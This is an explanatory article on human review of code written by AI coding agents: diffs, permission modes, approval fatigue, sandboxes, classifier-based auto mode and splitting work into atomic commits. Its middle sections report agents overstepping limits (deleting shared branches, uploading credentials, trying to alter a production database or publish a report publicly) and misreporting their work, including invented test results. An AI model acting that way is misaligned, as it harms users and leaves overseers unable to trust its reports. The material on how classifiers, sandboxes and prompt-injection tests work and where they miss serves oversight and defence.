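# Human Review of Code Changes Written by AI Agents

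## Diffs, commits and the points where a person can check an agent's change

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a software project's files, runs commands, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent can change many lines of code while nobody watches. The usual safeguard is code review, which programmers already did for each other. Before a change takes effect, a person reads the diff, a list of the lines the change adds and removes.

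Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to limit failed logins to five per account in 15 minutes, to make passwords harder to guess. After five failures within 15 minutes, the site should reject every further attempt on that account until the oldest of the five is more than 15 minutes old. The task is small, but a mistake can let an attacker in or lock customers out.

### How an agent works through a task

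The agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's tool. A program on the developer's machine sends a language model the developer's request, standing instructions and a list of tools the model may use. The model's reply is either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, appends the output to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool request. This can take hundreds of tool calls, so a developer who typed one sentence may come back to a project in which dozens of files have changed.

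For the login task, the agent would probably search for the code that handles logins, read that file and nearby ones, and make an edit. It might then write a test that makes five failed login attempts and then a sixth, run it, read the error message, edit the code again and rerun the test. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups such steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, but says these phases blend together.

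The agent also decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops working on an ordinary request when it judges the task complete or needs more context. A closing message such as "I added the login limit" is therefore a claim that somebody still has to check. Long sessions are another reason to check, because a model can take in only so much text at once. Near that limit, Claude Code replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The summary keeps the user's requests, but Anthropic warns that it may lose detailed instructions from early on, so a condition like "leave the password-reset page alone" can be lost halfway through the work.

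### Reading a diff

Here is a diff for the login task, in the format of Git, the most widely used program for keeping track of versions:

```diff
--- a/login.py
+++ b/login.py
@@ -12,5 +12,7 @@
     account = find_account(name)
-    # TODO: limit failed logins
+    if count_failures(account, minutes=15) >= 5:
+        return "Too many attempts. Try again later."
     if not password_matches(account, password):
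+        record_failure(account)
         return "Wrong name or password."
     return start_session(account)
```

The first two lines name the old and new versions of the file. The third shows that the five lines starting at line 12 have become seven. Below that, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one. Lines with neither sign are unchanged and are included for context.

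The code first finds the account that belongs to the given name. The diff replaces a programmer's reminder to limit failed logins some day with a check that stops the login and tells the visitor to try later if the account has five or more failures in the last 15 minutes. Otherwise, the code checks the password. If the password is wrong, the code now records the failure and, as before, answers that the name or password is wrong. If the password is right, it logs the visitor in.

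The diff shows every edited line in this file, but much of the behaviour depends on code elsewhere, including the code that counts the failures. If that code keeps its count in the memory of one server, a shop with four servers allows up to twenty guesses, and a reader couldn't tell that from these eleven lines.

The other terms describe where a change goes next. A repository is a project's files together with their history. A commit is a set of changes recorded in that history with a name, a date and a short message. A branch is a separate line of commits, which lets work on the login limit continue without affecting the main version. When the work seems ready, the developer opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to bring the branch into the main version. Colleagues can see the diff and comment on individual lines on the PR's page, on a site such as GitHub. To merge is to accept the proposal.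 To revert is to add a commit that undoes an earlier one; the history keeps both. To deploy is to put the merged version on the machines that customers use.

### Four points at which a person can stop a change

A rule that somebody must look at a change "before it is saved" can refer to four different moments.

**Before the edit reaches the disk**, the person running the agent can approve or reject it. They see one proposed edit or command at a time, usually before the rest of the change exists. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode from August 14, 2026. Many users therefore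 see no edits in advance unless they choose to. Those who do review edits in advance run into approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many requests.

Undoing a mistake at this stage is usually easy. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, and pressing Escape twice brings up the earlier state. But this doesn't cover files changed by a command rather than a direct edit, and it can't undo changes to databases, outside services or deployments. If the agent has created a table of failed logins in the team's shared database, rewinding the files won't remove it.

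**Before the commit**, the same developer usually decides whether to make it, although an agent will also commit its own work when a user asks it to. The developer can now see the whole diff across all files and run the program. A bad commit takes a few minutes to fix, because it is still on one machine and no colleague has built on it.

Before the merge, a second person normally reviews the change, either a colleague or a maintainer of the project. The PR page shows them the diff, a description of the change, the results of the automated checks and the earlier discussion. They can approve the change, reject it or ask for revisions. After the merge, a revert undoes the change, and on a quiet project that may be enough. On a busy project, other people may have since edited the new lines or written code that relies on them, and somebody then has to separate their work from the change by hand.

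**Before deployment**, who decides varies more than at the other points. It may be a release manager or the team on call. Some teams have a program that deploys every merge automatically, so approving the merge also approves the deployment. The person checking typically looks at a list of merged changes, test results and perhaps a trial copy of the site, and seldom at the changed lines. Going back to the previous version can be quick, but it doesn't bring back customers who left because they could not log in, or recover what an attacker took after getting through a faulty limit.

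The merge is usually the first time someone other than the agent's user reads the code, and no one ordinarily reads it after that. Most research on code review is about this point.

### What review is for

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the earliest formal version of code review, a procedure IBM used only to find errors. Four people took part: the program's designer, the programmer who coded it, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each studied the material alone. They then met while one of them, usually the coder, paraphrased the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch. For systems software, they got through about 150 lines of code an hour. Sessions lasted two hours at most because teams found fewer errors after that.

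In Fagan's inspections, the group was there to find errors and was not allowed to look for solutions. His reason was largely economic, because fixing an error early cost 10 to 100 times less than fixing it in the last half of the process. In one program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and the code found 82% of all the errors discovered by the end of six months' use. That figure comes from a single program by two programmers, and it leaves out any errors that had not yet been found.

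Meetings of this kind were slow and hard to schedule. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes what replaced them. Research in the 1990s found that inspectors caught most defects while preparing alone, which made the meeting seem unnecessary. Contributors to open-source projects such as the Linux kernel, who could not meet anyway, sent their diffs to mailing lists, where volunteers commented on them. Google had a web-based review tool by 2006, and GitHub, launched in 2008, made the pull request popular.

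In *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft, where it was informal, tool-based and part of the working week. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, while 39% put improving working code first, for instance by making it more readable. People also reviewed code to learn from each other, to know what the rest of the team was doing, and to make sure that more than one person understood each part.

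The comments did not match the motives. Only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements to the code. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 were about logical slips such as a wrong condition, and five were about security. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that relying on review for quality assurance "may be fraught". But their count doesn't measure how good reviewers are at finding defects, because nobody knew how many the changes contained.

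Code review today has four main purposes, and all four apply to the login limit. A reviewer looks for faults, such as each server keeping its own count of wrong passwords. They check that the change does what the shop asked for, and perhaps whether the shop asked for the right thing, since anyone who knows a customer's login name can now lock that customer out by typing five wrong passwords. They also learn how the code works, which will matter if the limit fails while the author is on holiday.

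The remaining purpose of review is to make a named person answerable for a change. Some managers in Bacchelli and Bird's study already wanted review so that nobody could "secretly" make a change that breaks things. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request, citing security and the need for human responsibility. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues for abolishing human review of most changes, but would keep it for regulated code where a named person must bear legal accountability.

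### What is new when the author is an agent

Reviewers have long relied on authors as well as on review tools. The developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said the hardest part of review was understanding why a change had been made. Comments and highlighted lines helped only partly, and 20% to 40% of the time reviewers talked to the author in person.

That remedy fails if the author does not know either. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. 49% said that authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before AI-assisted writing, while 26% said less often. One developer said he gets answers like "AI just did this and I left it like that." Reviewers also used to read more lightly when a colleague had a good record. Another developer said that this no longer works, because reviewers cannot tell from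 the name on a pull request how much of the code that colleague has read.

Some results from the same survey point the other way. Of the respondents, 47% said descriptions that lacked needed context had become less common, while 20% said more common, and respondents reported no clear change in how often they lacked the author's reasoning. This is probably because agents write fluent descriptions. If so, a good description is now weaker evidence that the person submitting the change understands it. All of these figures are recollections from one company, where about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, so they are a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

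Agents also write code faster than people can inspect it. At Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour, with at most two two-hour sessions a day, a team of four could inspect about 600 lines of systems code daily. An agent can write that much in one turn of its loop, so the volume of changes waiting for review has grown. Kamalı and colleagues say that AI reduces the effort of writing code but makes reviewing it harder and riskier.

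Monperrus draws the most radical conclusion, that a separate agent should review most changes and call in a person when it is uncertain or the risk is high. He argues that review made sense as an independent check on a human author, but that a person reading hundreds of plausible lines from an agent will approve them because they look correct and the tests pass. He argues from earlier studies and presents no new measurements, and he compares agents at their most thorough with human reviewers at their most hurried. But the weakness he points to is real. If the developer who asked for the login limit opens the pull request without reading the diff, the colleague who reviews it is the first person to read the code.

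## Choosing when the agent must stop for approval

Before the agent starts on the login limit, someone has to choose a permission mode, the setting that determines which of the agent's actions must wait for a person's approval. Many developers keep the default mode, but the choice deserves more thought because an agent can do harm while it works, and reading the code afterwards won't undo that harm or even reveal it.

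### Five settings

| Setting | What the developer sees during the run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every edit and command | Each proposed edit and the text of each command | Claude Code's Manual mode |
| Accept edits, ask about commands | The text of commands; edits appear later in the diff | Codex's editing tool, with its sandbox off |
| Run freely inside a sandbox | Requests to reach a file or server outside it | Codex's default for commands |
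| Let a classifier decide | Occasional questions after the classifier blocks something | Claude Code's auto mode, Codex's Auto-review |
| Ask nothing until the pull request | Nothing they have to answer | Claude Code on the web |

A sandbox is a set of limits the operating system places on a program, such as which folders it may change and which servers it may contact. A classifier here is a second model that reviews the agent's actions in modes such as auto mode.

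Coding tools combine these settings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the controls in six of them. Codex lets its agent edit any file in the project, asks before the agent reads a file elsewhere, and blocks it from writing there. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Codex offers to run it again outside the sandbox. GitHub Copilot, in the editor VS Code, asks before it writes to project files and keeps its file tools out of other folders. In Copilot and Claude Code, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on.

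Rules for file tools don't apply to the shell, the program through which an agent runs commands. An agent that isn't allowed to open a password file with its reading tool can often print it with the command `cat`. Zhong and colleagues found this kind of loophole in 77 of the 290 reports they collected of damaged, deleted or leaked files.

The risk of letting an agent work without approval until the pull request depends on where the agent runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a cautious setup, in which each session of Claude Code on the web runs on an isolated machine. The credentials for the shared repository stay outside that machine, and a separate program checks that the agent pushes only to its assigned branch. Turning off all prompts on one's own computer is reckless, because the agent can reach everything its user can. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive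 Claude Code sessions start that way.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Users could approve prompts at either rate and still be reading them, since most requests are harmless and should be approved.

A better test includes a request that the reviewer should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

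That decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain why five in six testers approved the command early on. Some may not have cared, since they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. Others may not have understood the command. Showing fewer prompts would help with fatigue, but not with indifference or confusion.

Working developers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click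 something".

In the same survey, though, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of anything unexpected. An approval prompt can still get their attention if it is rare and looks different from earlier ones.

People also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's API. The Decoder reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users may have come to trust the agent, or they may be tired of approving its actions, and it isn't possible to tell which from usage figures.

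By June 2026, half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic. Many of those rules allow any Python or Node program, which is close to allowing everything, because an agent can write a Python program to do nearly anything.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, against 3% of individual approval requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan is in ordinary language, comes before the work and leaves more room for disagreement. Still, users who reject this many plans are evidently reading some of them.

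### What a prompt leaves out

Even an attentive developer can only judge what the prompt shows. Zhong and colleagues gathered their 290 reports from GitHub issues, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database, covering February 2024 to March 2026, and identified the causes of each. The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. Some reports fall into both groups.

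These published complaints and security findings show how approval fails, but not how often agents cause harm or how often a prompt stopped it. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In another case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex showed a script of several chained commands and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. A user who accepts that offer won't be asked before later `sed -i` edits.

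Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent is running. They warn that each click on "always allow" expands what the agent may do, and that the products have no good way to narrow it again. Permission that a developer grants on Monday to speed up a harmless job may still apply on Friday, when the job is different.

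Blocking commands by name is unreliable. A rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop a short Python program from deleting the same files. In 52 of the 290 reports, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect.

### Rules written in advance

One remedy is to have people decide once, calmly, before the work begins. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

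One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a language model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the person for approval. The remaining 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who judged every action blocked 60% of the seven oversteps, those who had the model's help blocked 54%, and the rule writers blocked 40%. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers were 20 percentage points behind the people who judged every action. Their 14.5-point gap to the people who had the model's help was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

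The rules had so little effect because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the oversteps they saw, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. Of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in the rule writers' group, people had approved 133 at the prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Part of that difference arose because people who had chosen "never" for private information no longer saw those prompts, which left the more permissive people to answer them. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group, so assignment was not fully random. But the rule writers blocked less even when their automatic refusals count as blocks.

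The model's filter cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but the group that had it still saw all seven oversteps and was no stricter about them. Fewer prompts therefore didn't improve judgement, at least in a session this short. These results don't show how a developer would handle shell commands, but the finding about "ask" seems likely to carry over. If the rule is "Ask before pushing" rather than "Never push to the main branch", the developer has to decide at each push, possibly late in the afternoon when they want to go home.

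### Putting a sandbox or a classifier in the person's place

A sandbox makes many approval requests unnecessary, because a command that can't reach anything valuable doesn't need approval. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code, though that figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. If it restricts only files, the agent can send out any key stored in a folder it can still read. If it restricts only the network, the agent may be able to change a system file and get around the restriction.

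The sandbox's boundary is hard to set. To test the login limit, the agent may need a database that runs outside the sandbox. The test then fails, the tool offers to rerun it without the sandbox, and the developer has to approve requests again. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes poorly suited to the work contributed to 41 reports. Some blocked test suites and builds, and repeated offers to run without protection pushed users to turn the sandbox off. Others let the agent delete project files or leak credentials that were inside the sandbox.

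Sandboxes also vary in what they cover. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands, but Anthropic warns that the file tools and any connected tool servers still run directly on the computer. To confine those too, the user has to run the whole program inside a container or virtual machine. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company wants safety to depend on fixed limits like these, not only on prompts or the model's behaviour. Anthropic revised its designs after failures that included problems with network routes it had deliberately left open.

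A classifier can compare an action with what the user asked for, which a sandbox can't do. In the original design of Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, reading files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the project, because the developer can review those edits later through version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

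The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removes the tool output because that may contain prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has planted in a web page or file. A fast first pass flags any doubtful action, and a slower second pass re-examines the flagged actions.

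On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the two passes together blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because there were only 52 cases, that last rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

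In the later study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the testers refused only six of the commands the classifier let through. A person who reviewed commands as those testers did would therefore catch very few of the dangerous ones the classifier missed.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the job, and because a model graded the harm.

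Auto mode's results against prompt injection are due more to the underlying model than to the classifier. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded with the classifier off. The classifier's counterpart in Codex made a larger difference. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% succeeded in Auto-review, a mode OpenAI has since released a new version of.

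All of these figures come from Anthropic, which makes auto mode, or from tests it paid for. Anthropic itself says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action, and that it shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Auto mode looks better than approval prompts mainly because so few people read the prompts that carefully.

### Harm that never appears in the diff

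A person can read the finished change whatever the approval setting, but a diff lists only changes to files that the version-control program tracks. Suppose the agent builds the online shop's software to test the login limit, and one of the outside packages contains malicious code. During the build, that code reads the developer's SSH key, which gives access to the shop's servers, and sends it to a stranger. The diff shows only a few changed lines in `login.py`, so a reviewer reading it would not see that the key was stolen.

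Git doesn't record changes to files outside the project's folder or to files the developer has told it to ignore, which often include those that hold passwords. An agent can also delete the folder where Git keeps its history. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks involved harm outside the project. Among the cases where they could tell whether the user had recovered, the loss was at least partly permanent in 40% and easy to repair in 31%.

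The agent won't reliably report problems itself. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

Much of this harm can happen without an attacker. Anthropic's internal log of agents' misbehaviour includes deleting branches from a shared repository after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster, and trying to alter a production database. In another case, Anthropic says, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped it. If the attempt had succeeded, nobody reading the code from that session would have seen any sign of it.

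At least for files, users could have a better record of what an agent does. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, an experimental file system that holds back everything the agent writes, inside or outside the project, until the user accepts it. The user can review the effects instead of guessing them from the commands. For example, if the agent adds a key to the file that controls remote logins, that file appears as changed. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

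In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents that could see the effects of their changes noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold, so the user could still reject them. On 112 ordinary tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. However, YoloFS can't reverse effects on outside services or remote databases, and neither can Claude Code's rewind.

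### A rule based on reversibility and reach

In most cases, whether an agent should stop for approval depends on whether the developer can undo the action with what they already have, and on who is affected before they undo it. The agent can act without a prompt when the action is easy to undo and touches only the developer's own copy. When an action is hard to undo and affects other people, the agent should have to wait for a person's approval or be unable to carry it out alone.

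Practitioners already sort requests roughly this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 82% were more willing to grant access in an isolated environment. Most (69%) were less willing to allow deletion, and 56% would never give an agent full administrator rights.

Here is the rule applied to six things an agent might do while it works on the shop:

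| Action | Can the developer undo it? | Who feels it first? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit `login.py` | Yes, from the last commit | The developer | No prompt; read the diff later |
| Run the tests | Usually, if they use a test database | The developer | No prompt, inside a sandbox |
| Install a package new to the project | Not if its installer steals a key | The developer, then anyone the key exposes | Ask, and install it inside a sandbox |
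| Delete files that Git doesn't track | Only from a backup | The developer | Ask with a list of the files, or copy them first |
| Push to its own branch of a private repository | Mostly | Colleagues | Allow that branch and block the others |
| Alter the production database | Often not | Customers | Keep the password from the agent |

Whether an action needs approval depends on circumstances that the developer can change. An edit to `login.py` is safe to undo only if the developer committed their own unfinished work before the agent started. Pushing a branch is much riskier if the repository is public, because a stranger can copy a password from the code before anyone removes it. Reading a folder of customer records while the agent has network access can leak them, even though reading files seems harmless in most projects. The approval rule covers only what the agent does during the run, and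 whether anyone needs to read the resulting code before the merge is a separate decision.

For the production database, withholding the password from the agent works better than an approval prompt. The prompt would arrive among dozens of others, and the developer might approve it as quickly as a request to list files. Without the password, the agent can write a command but can't run it. The developer has to open the database, paste the command in and run it themselves, which gives them a reason to read it.

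## Splitting the task into single changes before the agent starts

After choosing a permission mode, the developer has to decide how much work to give the agent at once. A prompt like "Limit failed logins" leaves that decision to the agent, which may return the limit, a reorganised login page and some tidying in a single diff. The reviewer then has to work out which lines change what the site does before judging any of them. Separating these changes is easier before the agent starts, when the task is still a few sentences long.

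### Three tests for an atomic change

An atomic change has one purpose, passes its automated checks without any later change, and leaves everything else working if a developer reverts it.

Even a short change can have more than one purpose. Google's *Small CLs*, a guide for programmers (a CL, or changelist, is Google's term for a proposed change), defines the right size as one self-contained change and keeps the tests for new behaviour with the code. The login limit therefore belongs with a test that makes six failed attempts, but a fix to the date format on the order page should be a separate change, even if it is one line long.

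The Linux kernel project requires the kernel to build and run after every patch in a series. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two edits that fail this test when separated. A program has a list of the storage systems it can use, with `local` as the only entry, and a setting that names `local` as the default. One edit replaces the entry with `sqlite`, and the other changes the default to `sqlite`. Whichever edit comes first, the program looks up a name that isn't in the list and crashes as it starts, so the two edits form one atomic change.

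Such dependencies are easy to miss. Jiang and colleagues took 131 patches that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had written for Python projects, with a median of seven files and 350 added lines, and split them into commits using four existing methods. Depending on the method, 20.6% to 37.4% of the resulting histories contained at least one version that didn't run. Even this check was lenient, because it tested only whether the project's tests would load, not whether they passed. Their own tool tries out every version and merges commits that don't work separately. All its histories ran, with a median of eight commits per patch.

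Faults are also easier to trace when every version in the history runs. Git's `bisect` command picks the middle version for testing, then the middle of whichever half must contain the fault, so it can find one bad commit among eight in three tests. If the middle version doesn't start, the developer can't tell which half contains the fault.

The third test, a clean revert, is easiest to pass soon after the merge, before other changes build on this one.

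### Plan first, then one commit at a time

The developer first asks the agent for a written plan, before it edits anything. A useful plan lists the changes in order, with the purpose of each, the files it touches and the check that will show it works. The plan also lists what the agent must not change. Reading the plan takes a few minutes, and people seem to read plans, since Claude Code users reject them far more often than they refuse permission requests.

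Plans deserve reviewers' attention. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, analysed the sessions in which Claude wrote a 21,000-line program with no human-written code. Claude's answers were accurate 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, but only 79.4% when it proposed a design. These figures come from one project, and language models helped to grade the answers. In the same project, 46% of the user's instructions bundled two or more requests. In one, the user told Claude to commit its work, update a to-do list, advise on splitting a long file and look for other long files.

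The plan should put restructuring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, in its own change. The reviewer can then treat any difference in behaviour as a mistake. If the same diff also adds new behaviour, the reviewer has to decide for every moved line whether a difference is intentional. Google also advises this separation, but allows small clean-ups, such as renaming a local variable, inside another change.

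The agent then carries out one step, runs the checks and commits before starting the next. If a step goes wrong, the developer can go back to the previous commit and keep the earlier work. After each commit, the developer compares the changed files with the plan and undoes any edit the plan doesn't mention, even an improvement, because somebody has to read and maintain it. An edit that looks worthwhile can become a separate request.

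Steps that depend on each other usually go in a stack. Each branch starts from the previous branch instead of the main version, so each pull request shows only its own lines. Google suggests stacking so that an author can keep working while a reviewer reads the earlier change. An agent can build a whole stack in an hour, but if the reviewer then objects to the change at the bottom, the agent has to redo everything above it, including diffs that colleagues have already approved. It is safer to have the agent pause for review after any step that later ones rely on heavily.

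A patch can also be split after the agent has finished. Google warns authors that this can be a lot of work, but the tool by Jiang and colleagues took less than five minutes per patch on average. The drawback is that the tool reproduces the original code exactly, so an unrequested feature ends up in its own commit, which someone still has to notice and discard.

### The login limit in four pieces

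Suppose the developer at the online shop skips the plan and types one sentence. The agent returns a change of 1,150 lines in 23 files, and all the tests pass. The developer sorts the lines by purpose and finds that 430 of them serve the request. The other 720 reformat files that have nothing to do with logins, add a page where staff can see locked accounts, and replace the library that reads the shop's settings. Nobody asked for any of that, so the developer drops it and has the agent rebuild the rest as a stack of four pull requests, each with its own tests:

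| Change | Lines | What a reviewer can ask | What a revert costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring: move three copies of the password check into one function | 180 | Does every way of logging in still work, with no existing test altered? | Customers notice nothing, but the changes built on it must come out first |
| Counter store: record failures in a table that all four servers share | 140 | Do two failures at the same instant both count? What happens if the database is down? | Nothing until the limit uses it; the table itself stays until someone deletes it |
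| The limit: refuse attempts after five failures in 15 minutes | 60 | Does the site refuse the sixth attempt even with the right password? Do refused attempts prolong the wait? | The messages go too, and attackers can guess freely again |
| Messages and logging: tell visitors how long to wait and log each lockout | 50 | Does the message reveal which accounts exist? Does the log contain passwords? | Visitors get a shorter message and support staff lose the log |

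A reviewer could have asked all these questions about the original change, but the 60 lines that can let an attacker in or lock customers out made up about 5% of it and were mixed in with hundreds of reformatted lines. Now those 60 lines have their own pull request, and the reviewer can spend half an hour on them.

The split also helps when something breaks. Suppose customers complain on a Saturday that the site locks them out after two wrong passwords. The person on call reverts the messages and the limit, 110 lines in all, and leaves the rest in place. Customers can then log in. Reverting the original, unsplit change would also remove the staff page, bring back the old settings library and undo the formatting of files that colleagues may have edited since. Git would probably report conflicts, which somebody would have to resolve by hand over the weekend.

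### Whether smaller changes get better reviews

The most familiar figures on review size come from a ten-month study at the networking company Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product before it entered version control. The study ended in May 2006 and covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer faults per 1,000 lines once a review exceeded 200 lines. It recommends reading about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, for at most 60 to 90 minutes. According to the article, a reviewer who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

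These are sensible rules of thumb, though the review speeds they allow are two to three times faster than those of Fagan's inspections at IBM. The evidence for them is weaker than their fame suggests. SmartBear ran the study and sold the review tool that the Cisco developers used. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that the study was about lightweight review "using our tool", and SmartBear quotes the Cisco team calling that tool "the best product out there". The article omits the statistical methods and refers readers to SmartBear's book for them.

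A bigger problem is that nobody knew how many faults the code contained, so faults found per line can't show what share of them reviewers caught. Suppose a reviewer finds four faults in a change of 200 lines and six in one of 600. The density halves, from 20 to 10 per 1,000 lines, even though the reviewer found more faults. The reviewer may have missed many faults in the larger change, or the extra 400 lines may have been a mechanical rename with no faults. The average Cisco review covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, so some must have been very large. Bulk changes like that rename could account for part of the drop in density.

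In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the code before the review, and reviewers then found hardly any faults. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while explaining the code, or the reviewers only checked that it matched the notes. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had caught the mistakes. If so, notes from an agent won't have the same effect, because no person has to reread the code to write them.

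By convention, Google considers a change of 100 lines usually reasonable and one of 1,000 lines usually too large, but the reviewer decides and may reject a change for its size alone. The number of files also matters, so 200 lines may be fine in one file but too much across 50.

Experiments test more directly whether mixing purposes harms review. In a study by Tao and Kim, students answered questions about a change more accurately, and in about the same time, when it was split into groups of related edits. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) followed this up with 28 professional developers and students. Everyone reviewed about 100 changed lines in a small arcade game. The changes included a restructuring, a new feature and three planted faults. Half the participants got a single pull request, and the others got the restructuring and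 the feature separately.

The people with the single pull request found 20 faults and those with two found 17, out of a possible 42 in each group. That difference is well within chance. Both groups took about 13 or 14 minutes. False alarms fell from six with the single pull request to one with two. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but with so few cases and no correction for the number of comparisons, it could be due to chance. The test was also a weak one, since 100 lines is a small change even before it is split. Earlier work that di Biase and colleagues cite found that reviewers do worse on longer, more complex changes. So there is some reason to expect that splitting helps people understand a large change, but no good evidence yet that it helps them find more faults.

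Small changes also don't reach the main version sooner. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) examined 845,316 pull requests in 100 popular projects and found no relation between size and time to merge. It found the same in another 401,790 reviews on two other platforms. A pull request probably spends most of that time waiting for someone to open it, and a shorter diff doesn't reduce that wait.

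### Size and acceptance of agents' pull requests

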